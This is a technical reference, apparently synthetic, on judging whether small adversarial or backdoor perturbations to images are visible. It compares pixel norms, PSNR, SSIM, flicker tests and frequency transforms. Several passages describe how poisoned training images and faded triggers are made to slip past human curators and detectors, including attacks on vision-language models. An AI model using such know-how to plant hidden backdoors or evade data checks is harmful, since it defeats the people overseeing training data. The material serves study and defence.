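# Measuring whether small image perturbations are visible: pixel differences, frequency differences and human tests

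## What a small perturbation is and what "invisible" can mean

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds one number for brightness in a grey image, or three numbers for red, green and blue in a colour image. In the common 8-bit format, these are whole numbers from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (as much of it as the screen can show). A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a usual input size for image-recognition software, therefore contains 150,528 numbers.

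A perturbation is a grid of numbers with the same shape as the image, and each number is added to the matching number in the image. If x is the original image and δ is the perturbation, the altered image is x + δ. With a perturbation of +3, a value of 117 becomes 120, but a value of 254 becomes 255, the highest value the format allows. Researchers usually limit how much any value may change, and they write this limit, called the budget, as a fraction of 255. A budget of 1/255 allows each entry of δ to be −1, 0 or 1, while a budget of 4/255 allows entries from −4 to 4, a change of at most about 1.6% of the full range.

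Such small changes can make an AI system misread an image completely, or corrupt a model that learns from it. Papers on these changes usually also claim that people cannot see them. There are several ways to test that claim, and they do not always give the same result.

### Two uses, and who might be looking

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a trained model misreads it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term for images that differ only slightly from ones the model handles correctly. Some later writers, including Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use it for any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as another image. Questions about visibility mostly concern the narrower kind, because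 they require an original image to compare with.

A poisoned image affects the model earlier, during training. The attacker places it in the training data so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. Usually this is a backdoor attack, in which the model learns to link a pattern, the trigger, with an answer the attacker chose. The model behaves normally on images without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the fault. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes triggers ranging from an obvious sticker-like patch to a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

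The two uses expose the image to different viewers. An adversarial example may reach someone who checks a model's inputs, such as a content moderator or a guard beside a face-recognition camera. This person sees one image, perhaps for a few seconds, and normally has no original to compare it with. A poisoned image may reach a curator who skims a training set of many thousands of pictures and can look at most of them only briefly or not at all.

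Software can help the curator find poisoned images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000. They trained a simple classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst fits included about 20 poisoned images, whereas 300 picked at random would have contained fewer than one on average. The poisoned images stood out because they were mislabelled. The standard attack adds a trigger to pictures of other things and labels them all as, for instance, "bird", so a person can spot the wrong label without noticing the trigger.

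Turner and colleagues then made poisoned images whose labels look right, and they also faded the trigger, a 3 × 3 black-and-white pattern in the corner. At full strength, the pattern replaces the original pixels. In the fainter versions shown in the paper, it changes their values by 64, 32 or 16 steps. They also tested their models with the trigger at full strength, because an attacker may need to hide it in the training set but not once the model is in use.

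### Pictures printed next to each other

The early evidence that perturbations were invisible came from printed figures. Szegedy and colleagues showed the original photograph, the difference, and the altered photograph in a row. They called the change "hardly perceptible" in the abstract and "imperceptible" in the body, but did not test it with people. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the same layout for what became the best-known picture in the field. A model labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When a perturbation of about one step on the 0-to-255 scale is added, which the caption calls "imperceptibly small", the model labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

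A figure of this kind is useful because readers can look for themselves, but it is weak evidence. The authors choose the image, readers see it at whatever size and quality their page or screen provides, and nobody counts how many of them spot a difference.

The middle panel is a difference image, which is the altered image minus the original. Shown without adjustment, it would be nearly useless because many of its values are negative and the rest are nearly black. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the difference by ten and added 128, so that "no change" appears as mid-grey. With a budget of 4/255, adding 128 alone would give values from 124 to 132, an almost flat grey. Multiplying by ten first widens the range to 88 to 168, which shows clear structure. Goodfellow and colleagues printed their pattern before scaling it down, so it appears roughly 140 times stronger than the one they added to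 the panda. A difference image shows where the change lies and what shape it has, but how conspicuous it looks depends on the amplification. Someone viewing the altered image sees the change unamplified and combined with the original picture.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) is an early study that included a human test. The researchers altered handwritten digits, small grey images of 784 pixels, until a model read them as other digits. Successful alterations changed 32 pixels on average, setting each to full intensity. The researchers then recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them whether each sample they saw was a digit and, if so, which one.

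| What participants saw | Called a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits (74 people) | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Altered, below 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| Altered, above 14.29% of pixels changed | not given | 71% |

The results for the altered digits came from 184 people, who saw 1,707 samples between them. In the last experiments, 203 people judged 5,355 samples in which the researchers varied how much the value of each altered pixel changed. They identified 95% of the samples correctly overall, and about 90% when the pixel values changed by the full range. The three groups add up to more than 349 people, so some presumably took part more than once.

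Papernot and colleagues concluded from these results that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation", because people still classified the digits correctly. But the experiment tested, with a decent number of people, whether altered digits remain legible, which doesn't establish whether the alterations are visible. The participants never saw the originals beside the altered versions, and nobody asked them whether anything looked wrong. A person who noticed every stray white dot and still read a "4" would have counted in favour of the claim. Elsewhere in the paper, Papernot and colleagues call the added pixels "speckles" and remark that removing ink seems harder for the eye to detect than adding it.

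Attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, now come with the same claim that the perturbation is invisible. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, for example, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) make a model describe a tank as an ambulance. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, leave the altered images out of their figures and instead state that no pixel value changes by more than 1.6% of the range. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) goes further, claiming that a limit on the perturbation's size "ensures" that it stays imperceptible.

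### Four things people mean by "imperceptible"

The word "invisible" covers several standards, and an image can meet one while failing another. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker has to get past, and distinguished three standards for human observers. Work on detection software adds a fourth.

The strictest meaning of "invisible" for human eyes is that an observer who has the original and the altered image side by side cannot tell which is which. Gilmer and colleagues call this indistinguishability. They point out that it depends on how long the observer may look and whether the observer has any reason to search for differences, so it is never a property of the image alone. They also searched for a real product or service that an attacker could attack only with an indistinguishable image, and found no compelling case. A less noticeable change might help an attacker deny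 the attack or keep it going longer, but a somewhat more noticeable one would often be enough. This is a good argument against treating indistinguishability as a security requirement, but it is still a useful standard for measurement, because an altered image that nobody can tell from its original must also look as ordinary as the original and show the same content.

A looser standard is that the image looks normal on its own. The guard and the curator use this standard because neither has the original. A photograph can be clearly grainier than the original and still pass, because the observer does not know how grainy the original was. A full-strength black-and-white square in the corner of a bird picture is less likely to pass, which is why Turner and colleagues faded their trigger.

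An even looser standard is that the observer still recognises the content. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they don't mind if the picture is cropped or filmed off a television, as long as they can follow the fight. The 2015 digit study tested this standard but described its result in the terms of the side-by-side standard. Goodfellow and colleagues also relied on recognisability when they altered handwritten digits by a quarter of the full pixel range, around 64 steps, and justified the amount by noting that people can read such images without difficulty. Few people would miss a change of that size, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not suggest that it was invisible.

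The remaining sense of "invisible" is that software does not flag the image. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) describes a trigger for vision-language models that it calls visually imperceptible, and warns that a trigger can be hard to see and still stand out in a statistical analysis. In its results, one detector, given a random triggered image and a random clean one, would rank the triggered image as more suspicious about 99% of the time on one model and about 58% of the time on another, where chance would give 50%. The trigger was the same kind in both cases, so the gap is not evidence of how visible it is. Papernot and colleagues were also able to separate their altered digits from clean ones using simple arithmetic on neighbouring pixels, regardless of how the digits looked to people.

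The rest of this reference describes how to measure whether a perturbation is visible when the image is compared side by side with the original, and whether the perturbed image looks normal on its own. Whether people can still recognise the content and whether software can detect the perturbation are separate questions with their own tests.

### Coarse and fine changes, and the point where people notice

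Two perturbations can change every pixel by the same amount and still look quite different. Adding 4 to every value makes the whole picture slightly brighter. Alternately adding and subtracting 4 from pixel to pixel, like the squares of a chessboard, adds a very fine grain without changing the overall brightness. The two perturbations differ in spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern swings between light and dark over a given distance. Broad shading, such as the gradual darkening of an evening sky, has a low spatial frequency, while hair, woven cloth and film grain have a high one. Most photographs contain both, though the coarse patterns are much stronger. The patterns in a difference image can be sorted from coarse to fine in the same way as those in a photograph.

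A perturbation of any pattern becomes easier to see as it gets stronger. In psychology, the just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate, often half the time. *Localization of Just Noticeable Difference for Image Compression* (2023) describes one way to find it for still images. Observers look through increasingly compressed versions of a picture, pick the first one that looks different from the original, and click where they see the difference. Both the threshold and the locations vary from person to person, so a reliable estimate requires many observers.

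*Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?* (Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers combine these scattered thresholds into one for a group. They measure the share of viewers who notice nothing at each strength of distortion, and commonly set the group's threshold where that share is 75%, so a quarter of viewers can already see the difference at the threshold. Among the study's twenty viewers in ten homes, people from the same household tended to judge alike, while people with the same model of television in different homes did not. Zhu and colleagues take this as a hint that viewing conditions matter more than the type of screen, though they add that couples may simply share habits. The study used compressed video, and compression leaves different marks from a perturbation designed to fool a model. The idea that the threshold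 depends on the viewer and the room carries over to perturbations, but the particular values may not.

Researchers have four main ways to judge whether a perturbation is below that threshold. They can compare the original and perturbed images pixel by pixel, analyse the difference by spatial frequency, run both through a model of human vision, or show them to people and record what they see.

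## The case for comparing images pixel by pixel

In the spatial domain, where each number describes one pixel, researchers either look at the difference image or reduce it to a score. This requires only the two image files and some arithmetic, so anyone with the same files gets the same result, regardless of their screen or eyesight. The difference image also lets an investigator see immediately whether someone altered one corner of a photograph or all of it.

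Norms are also quick to compute, which *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) names as an important advantage. Speed matters because programs that search for adversarial examples repeatedly compare the altered image with the original. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest in which 156 attack programs each had 5,000 images to alter, for a total of up to 780,000 pictures. The organisers' software forced every altered picture inside the permitted limit, which no panel of human judges could have done.

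### Four norms

A norm turns a perturbation into one number. Let δᵢ be the i-th entry of the perturbation and n the number of entries, which is 150,528 in a 224 × 224 colour image.

| Norm | Formula | Meaning | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | number of δᵢ ≠ 0 | How many entries changed | How much each one changed |
| 1-norm | Σ abs(δᵢ) | Total change | Whether one entry changed by 10 or ten entries by 1 |
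| 2-norm | √(Σ δᵢ²) | Straight-line distance between the images | Whether one entry changed by 10 or a hundred entries by 1 |
| ∞-norm | max abs(δᵢ) | Largest single change | How many entries changed by that much |

For the 0-norm, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts changed pixels instead of changed colour values, so a pixel counts once even if all three of its colour values changed.

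Shuffling the entries of δ changes none of the four norms, so a perturbation gets the same score whether it falls on a face or on the wall behind it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) criticises norms for treating all pixels alike, when edges and eye-catching regions matter more.

Papers measure pixel values on different scales, which causes some confusion. Many rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 16 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, and a 2-norm shrinks by the same factor of 255. Others use the input range of their model. Goodfellow and colleagues give the budget for their panda as 0.007, which corresponds to one step out of 255 after the model's own conversion of the pixel values, although it would be nearly two steps on the 0-to-1 scale.

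### Mean squared error, PSNR and SSIM

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes, (1/n) Σ δᵢ². This is the 2-norm squared and divided by the number of entries, so it allows comparison between images of different sizes. PSNR puts the same quantity on a decibel scale:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

When PSNR rises by 10 decibels, the mean squared error falls to a tenth. A budget, which limits how much any pixel value can change, also sets a minimum PSNR. With a budget of 8, the mean squared error cannot exceed 64, so the PSNR is at least about 30.1 dB. The minimum is about 36.1 dB for a budget of 4 and about 24.0 dB for a budget of 16.

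Two different alterations to a 224 × 224 colour photograph can have the same total squared change. If every value goes up or down by 8, the squared changes add up to 150,528 × 64, or about 9.6 million. Altering only a 20 × 20 patch gives the same total if each of the patch's 1,200 values changes by about 90, because 9.6 million divided by 1,200 is about 8,028, the square of 89.6.

| | ±8 at every value | 20 × 20 patch, about 90 |
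|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 50,176 | 400 |
| 1-norm | about 1,204,000 | about 107,500 |
| 2-norm | about 3,104 | about 3,104 |
| ∞-norm | 8 | about 90 |
| Mean squared error | 64 | 64 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |

Most people would probably find the patch easier to see than the ±8 change, because it is a small square far too bright or too dark for its surroundings. In a cluttered photograph, though, the patch might pass for an object, while a change of ±8 across a clear sky could show up as grain. PSNR is the same for both copies, so it can't be used to tell which change is more visible. The ∞-norm differs between them, which is one reason to use it for a budget.

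SSIM takes some account of what surrounds a change. It slides a small window, often 11 × 11 pixels, over both images, usually in grey. For each position it uses the two average brightnesses m and m′, the two variances v and v′ (how much the values spread around the average) and the covariance c (how closely the two patterns rise and fall together):

SSIM = (2mm′ + 6.5)(2c + 58.5) / [(m² + m′² + 6.5)(v + v′ + 58.5)]

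The constants, rounded here, prevent division by a number close to zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over all window positions.

The formula gives different scores to three perturbations that all have a PSNR of 30.1 dB. Fine grain of ±8 on a plain mid-grey wall scores about 0.48, because it adds a pattern where there was none. The same grain over strong texture with a variance of 1,600 scores about 0.98. Brightening the whole grey wall by 8 scores 0.998. The two grain scores fit everyday experience, since grain is easier to see in a smooth sky than in a hedge.

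However, averaging can hide a small local change. Only about 2% of the window positions touch the 20 × 20 patch, so even if all of those scored zero, the patched photograph would still score about 0.98. Grain of ±8 would lower most photographs' scores below that, because most contain smooth areas, and SSIM would then rank the patched copy as closer to the original. In its usual grey form, SSIM also misses colour changes that don't affect brightness, and none of these scores accounts for the viewing distance or the screen.

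Researchers often use the scores together. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) starts from an attack that alters an image in 20 steps and keeps the successful version with the highest SSIM. This improved how the results looked at a budget of 20/255. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2022) reports PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS (a distance computed by a neural network) as "invisibility metrics" for poisoned images.

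### A set that defenders can train against

Someone who builds a defence needs a precise definition of the attacks it should withstand. "Any change that people cannot see" is not precise enough, because nobody can write a program that checks it. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that it uses an ∞-norm limit because visual indistinguishability depends on human perception, which is hard to define rigorously.

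*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that without such a statement, claims about a defence are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A stated limit also defines what counts as breaking the defence. If its designers claim that it withstands perturbations with a 2-norm of up to 1.5, an attack outside that limit may be informative, but it does not disprove their claim.

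The limit then becomes part of the training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets the problem up as

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ is the model's adjustable settings, y is the correct label, L measures how wrong the model is and S is the set of permitted perturbations. The inner part searches S for the perturbation that does the most damage. The outer part adjusts the model to do better on that image, and training repeats the two in turn. The search tends to wander out of S, so the program has to bring it back after each step. With an ∞-norm this takes almost no work. If a value was originally 117 and the budget is 8, the program replaces anything above 125 with 125 and anything below 109 with 109.

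A norm also makes it possible to prove that no perturbation up to a given size will change a classifier's answer. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) studies models that store a set of prototypes and give each new image the label of the closest one. Suppose an image lies at distance a from the nearest prototype with the right label and at distance b from the nearest with a wrong label. A perturbation of size ε can change either distance by at most ε. If b − a is greater than 2ε, no perturbation of that size or smaller can change the answer, even one that no attacker has thought of yet. Random testing gives much weaker assurance. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

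### "Small enough"

Norms match human vision poorly, and most people who use them admit it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) treats it as common knowledge that they are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for capturing perceptual similarity. Carlini and Wagner said in 2016 that no distance measured perceptual similarity perfectly.

The careful version of the claim requires only a budget so small that every change inside it is invisible. It does not cover changes outside the budget, so pixel distance need not match visibility there. Carlini and Wagner state this condition when describing the method behind the panda picture, where the budget is "sufficiently small so as to be undetectable". A slight rotation is almost impossible for people to notice, yet it produces a large norm. Critics often raise this as an objection, but the rotated photograph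 lies outside the budget, so it shows only that the budget excludes some changes people would miss. To refute the careful claim, a critic needs a visible change inside the budget.

When the allowed change to each pixel is very small, it is hard to dispute that the change is invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than one step, and argued that a sensible model should therefore not react to such detail. Nobody can see a change that rounding has removed from the file. The smallest change that survives rounding is one whole step. Carlini and Wagner made a well-known image-recognition model fail with changes of this size, by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, and called them "impossible to detect visually". They did not test this, but it is plausible for scattered one-step changes.

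Larger budgets allow much more than the fine speckle that attacks tend to produce. For example, a budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation that brightens a letter-shaped area of a grey wall by 8 levels and darkens the rest by 8, leaving a 16-level jump along the outline. The claim that every perturbation within this budget is invisible is true only if viewers miss the letter too. Adversarial examples that look clean, however many there are, support only a narrower claim about the patterns those attacks produce.

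Carlini and colleagues offer another argument for norm limits, one that does not depend on whether people can see the perturbations. They concede that these limits are "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but argue that a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. This is a good reason to keep testing models with norms, but it does not support calling the perturbations invisible.

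### Where 4, 8 and 16 came from

The limit of 16 goes back to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), an early paper on attacks that survive printing. The researchers altered 50,000 photographs from the large, labelled ImageNet collection, with budgets from 2 to 128. At the high end, their simplest method made pictures that even people could not recognise. After that, they used budgets of 16 or less because such changes are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)" and because the attacks already succeeded often enough. Only the first reason concerns visibility, and it was their own impression, which allows that some viewers would notice the changes.

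The 2017 competition drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random for each batch of 100 images. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes competition rules with the same range of 4 to 16 and says the constraints were there to "ensure the distortions were visually imperceptible". Within two years, a remark about small noise had become a guarantee that the noise could not be seen, but neither source cites a test on viewers to support it.

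Defence research settled on lower figures. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed the ∞-norm budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32 × 32 photographs, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these budgets from earlier work and explain that researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same, which requires the content to remain recognisable but doesn't require the perturbation to be invisible. Elsewhere, however, they contrast norm-limited perturbations with everyday image corruptions, which they say are "not imperceptible".

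RobustBench also ranks models under a 2-norm budget of 0.5 for CIFAR, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, this budget allows a change of about 2.3 steps in each, far less than 8. An attacker could instead use the whole budget on a single value, changing it by half the full range.

*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses thresholds chosen by looking at examples. It treats changes to a CIFAR-10 image as visible above 16, and the content as unrecognisable to people above 30.

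In 2025 and 2026, 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet are still the usual reference points for testing defences, while 16/255 is common in attacks designed to carry over to models the attacker cannot inspect. Other norms have their own conventions. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses 1-norm budgets of 10 and 20 for ordinary ImageNet models, again with values from 0 to 1. On a 224 × 224 image, a budget of 20 can change twenty values from 0 to 1, or every value by about 0.03 of a brightness step, which rounding would erase.

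### Printed pairs and amplified differences

Printing the original and altered pictures in a paper can hide the perturbation. Printing a picture at half size typically averages each block of four pixels, so a chessboard pattern of +8 and −8 cancels out, while a 20 × 20 patch shrinks to 10 × 10 but keeps its full contrast. JPEG compression of the figure can also remove fine patterns, and it adds artifacts to both pictures. Judging the perturbation therefore requires the original files at full size.

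Amplified difference images have the opposite problem, because they make small changes look large. Hammoud and Ghanem multiply their differences by 20, so a change of 8 appears as 160. Every change of 13 or more appears as full white, which makes a change of 13 look the same as a change of 90. At a factor of 25, every change of 11 or more appears as full white.

They also plot the absolute difference, which drops the minus signs. The ±8 copy from the earlier example then becomes a flat grey, whether its pattern was a chessboard, random grain or a uniform brightening. Adding 128 to the difference instead, as Szegedy and colleagues did, keeps the signs, though large amplified values still fall outside the displayable range.

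Difference images can mislead readers comparing attacks if software rescales each panel separately so that its largest difference appears white. Perturbations of one step and 16 steps can then look equally strong. Using the same scaling factor for the whole figure and stating it in the caption avoids this. In *BppAttack*, Wang, Zhai and Ma do this with a factor of 5 for a row of competing attacks, so readers can at least see which changes are larger.

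### Alternating the images in one place

Comparing two pictures side by side is hard, even with perfect copies on a good screen. Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, liken it to the children's game of spotting differences between two drawings. The observer studies a detail, remembers it, finds the matching place in the other picture and compares the two. If the pictures instead alternate in the same spot, the observer has half the area to search and doesn't have to remember details while looking from one place to another. Whatever differs between the pictures flickers, and people are most sensitive to flicker at around eight cycles a second, at least on bright displays.

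Engineers who test image compression have made switching between two images into a standard procedure. In a 2014 version, observers saw a still original next to a picture that switched between the original and the compressed copy at 7.5 cycles a second, and had to say which was still. The international standard ISO/IEC 29170-2 adopted the idea in 2015 and recommended ten cycles a second, though *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) gives eight as a typical rate. If observers cannot pick out the still picture, the compression counts as visually lossless. A laboratory experiment published in 2017 used the procedure with 120 people to test a compression method for display connections.

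There is less evidence on how much flicker helps than the standard might suggest. A small study by Men and colleagues found flicker about twice as sensitive as side-by-side comparison. They call the result preliminary because they ran the flicker tests in a laboratory and the side-by-side tests online. Their later, much larger 2021 experiment collected more than 1.7 million online responses on seven kinds of distortion. It tested flicker, enlargement and amplified differences, alone and in combination, and found that these aids generally made observers better at telling similar images apart.

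The same aids are part of the newer standard ISO/IEC 29170-3. According to *JPEG AIC2026* (2026), the older flicker test shows only whether people can distinguish a compressed image from its original, while the newer method measures quality in units of just-noticeable differences. These measurements depend on how the images are shown. Men and colleagues warn that a distortion of 1.5 units in a plain comparison might measure as much as 3 with an aid.

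Flicker is therefore a demanding test of whether a perturbation is visible. If careful observers miss a perturbation when the images alternate, it is very unlikely to be visible side by side on the same screen, or to a guard who sees only the altered copy. But observers may catch a perturbation under flicker that would go unnoticed in either of those situations.

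## The case for analysing the difference by frequency

Flicker and difference images show where two images differ, but they are less useful for finding a regular pattern too faint to see at any one place. Analysis by spatial frequency finds such patterns easily because it combines evidence from the whole image.

Suppose a 256 × 256 grey image contains random camera grain with a typical strength of 8 brightness steps, and someone adds one-pixel-wide vertical stripes that alternate between +1 and −1. At each pixel the grain is about eight times stronger than the stripes, so a viewer is unlikely to notice them. A frequency analysis multiplies the image by a matching pattern of stripes and adds up the 65,536 products. The added stripes contribute 1 at every pixel, for a total of 65,536. The grain's positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving about 8 × √65,536, or 2,048,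 so the stripes are 32 times stronger than the grain in this sum.

Triggers in poisoned images can leave traces of this kind. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) averaged the spectra of 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, with and without each of seven triggers, and did the same for 1,000 photographs of public figures with six triggers. In every case the altered images had much stronger fine components than the clean ones. A small square adds fine components because only fine waves can reproduce its sharp edges. Blending in a faint second photograph adds them by making neighbouring pixels less alike, and perturbations made under a 2-norm limit were fine-grained to begin with. Strong fine components do not indicate whether a change is visible, since they appear with obvious triggers, such as a white square, as well as faint ones. However, Zeng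 and colleagues built a detector based on them.

A spectrum also separates coarse changes from fine ones, which matters because people's sensitivity to faint patterns depends on spatial frequency. *StyleAT* (2026) uses spectra to compare two attacks on face recognition. One uses an image generator to change such things as the face's apparent age, pose and lighting. Over 90% of the energy of its difference image lies in waves that repeat fewer than about 15 times across the picture. For the other attack, the limit is about 30 times. In a 256 × 256 image, waves that repeat fewer than 15 times make up only about 1% of the spectrum's entries, so random grain would have about 1% of its energy there.

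### Fourier, cosine and wavelet transforms

The discrete Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. For a grey image f with M rows and N columns, it computes

F(u, v) = Σ f(p, q) · e^(−2πi(up/M + vq/N))

where the sum runs over every row p and column q. The number u counts how many times a wave repeats from top to bottom, and v counts how many times it repeats from left to right. The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine, since e^(−iθ) = cos θ − i sin θ. Each F(u, v) therefore holds two numbers, a and b, which record how well the image matches a cosine wave and a sine wave at that frequency. The magnitude √(a² + b²) gives the strength of the wave, and the squared magnitude is its energy. The phase, which is the direction of the point (a, b) from the origin, gives the position of the wave's crests. Colour images need a separate transform for each channel.

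In an image with 256 columns, the finest possible wave has 128 cycles, alternating between light and dark from one column to the next. Values of v above 128 repeat the slower waves in reverse order, so v = 255 has the same frequency as v = 1.

A spectrum plot normally shows only the magnitudes, with overall brightness (u = v = 0) moved to the centre. Most waves appear as two dots on opposite sides of the centre. Finer waves lie farther out, and a dot's direction from the centre shows the direction in which the wave varies. A photograph's spectrum is bright at the centre and fades outwards because strength falls steeply as frequency rises, as Zeng and colleagues and many before them found. Stripes appear as isolated dots, random grain as an even haze, and a long straight edge as a line through the centre at right angles to the edge.

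The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, does a similar job with cosines alone:

C(k, l) = s(k) · t(l) · Σ f(p, q) · cos(π(2p + 1)k / 2M) · cos(π(2q + 1)l / 2N)

Here s(0) = √(1/M) and s(k) = √(2/M) for every other k, and t is defined the same way, with N in place of M. These factors keep the total energy unchanged. The result is one real number per frequency. In a plot, coarse waves are at the top left and fine ones at the bottom right, so a reader expecting a Fourier plot will look for overall brightness in the wrong place. *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* (Rao, Wang and Liu, 2024) uses this layout in a figure that shows each image above its spectrum and the change the trigger made to the spectrum. Visible triggers disturbed the coarse components more strongly than invisible triggers did. However, the visible triggers were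 also larger changes overall, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of frequency.

A Fourier or cosine wave extends across the whole image, so its strength says nothing about where in the picture a pattern lies. A wavelet transform keeps some of that information. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, takes each 2 × 2 block of pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and replaces them with four numbers:

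- (a + b + c + d)/2, the coarse part
- (a − b + c − d)/2, the change from left to right
- (a + b − c − d)/2, the change from top to bottom
- (a − b − c + d)/2, the diagonal change

The first numbers from all the blocks form a half-size copy of the image, and the other three sets hold the fine detail. Repeating the split on each smaller copy separates out coarser detail each time. In a clear sky the detail numbers are close to zero, so even weak grain stands out where it occurs.

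### Stripes and halves

Two perturbations of a 256 × 256 grey image show how much sorting the difference by frequency can reveal. One is a pattern of one-pixel-wide vertical stripes that alternate between +8 and −8. The other adds 8 to the left half of the image and subtracts 8 from the right half.

| | Stripes | Halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 1-norm | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| 2-norm | 2,048 | 2,048 |
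| ∞-norm | 8 | 8 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |
| Fourier energy | 100% at 128 cycles | 81% at 1 cycle, 9% at 3, 3% at 5, the rest at higher odd numbers |
| Haar energy | 100% in left-to-right detail | 100% in the coarse part |

The stripes and the halves have equal norms because they contain the same pixel changes in different positions, but they look quite different. The stripes are the finest pattern the grid can hold in that direction, while the halves make one side of the picture lighter than the other, with a jump of 16 steps at the middle.

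The Fourier figures follow directly from the formula. Neither perturbation changes from top to bottom, so only entries with u = 0 can differ from zero. For the stripes, every product at v = 128 equals 8, which gives a magnitude of 8 × 65,536 = 524,288, and at every other frequency the products cancel. For the halves, the even frequencies cancel and the odd ones have magnitude

4,096 / sin(πv / 256)

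At v = 1 this is about 333,800. Its square is 40.5% of the total energy, and the matching entry at v = 255 contributes another 40.5%. The remaining 19% comes from two sharp edges, which a single smooth wave cannot reproduce. The second edge arises because the Fourier transform treats the image as if its right side joined its left.

The cosine transform treats the image as if it were mirrored at each edge, which gives slightly different numbers. The halves still have 81% of their energy at the lowest frequency above zero. But the stripes have only 81% at the highest frequency, with 9% two frequencies lower, because the finest cosine wave does not line up exactly with the pixels. A figure such as "81% at the highest frequency" therefore means little unless the paper names the transform.

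### What the transform cannot add

All three transforms are invertible, so software can recover the pixels from the transformed numbers with only rounding error. They are also linear, so the transform of x + δ is the transform of x plus the transform of δ. Adding a perturbation to the frequencies is therefore the same as adding some perturbation to the pixels. *T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about wavelets before proposing an attack that is not a simple addition.

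Total energy does not change either. This is Parseval's theorem, and for the Fourier transform it states that

Σ f(p, q)² = (1/MN) · Σ |F(u, v)|²

We can show this by writing each |F(u, v)|² as F(u, v) times its complex conjugate and multiplying out the two sums. Each pair of pixels then contributes one term, the product of their values times a wave that depends on the offset between them. When we sum over all frequencies, the waves cancel for two different pixels and add up to MN for a pixel paired with itself. This leaves only the squared pixel values, each multiplied by MN.

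If f is the perturbation, the left side is its squared 2-norm. With the right scaling, the 2-norm computed in the frequency domain therefore equals the 2-norm computed on pixels. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) relies on this when it limits the distance between clean and poisoned images only in the frequency domain, and notes that the distance in pixels is the same.

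The theorem also exposes scores that look new but are not. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Focal Frequency Loss for Image Reconstruction and Synthesis*, define a "log frequency distance" between two images as

LFD = log[(1/MN) · Σ |F₁(u, v) − F₂(u, v)|² + 1]

By Parseval's theorem, the term before the "+ 1" is the sum of squared pixel differences, so for images of a fixed size this score is PSNR on another scale, and reporting both adds no information. Their results confirm this. For 64 × 64 pictures of faces, they report a PSNR of 20.044 dB and an LFD of 14.785. A PSNR of 20.044 dB means a mean squared error of about 643.7, and the natural logarithm of 4,096 × 643.7 is 14.785. When their method raises the PSNR to 21.703 dB, the same calculation gives 14.403, which also matches the LFD they report.

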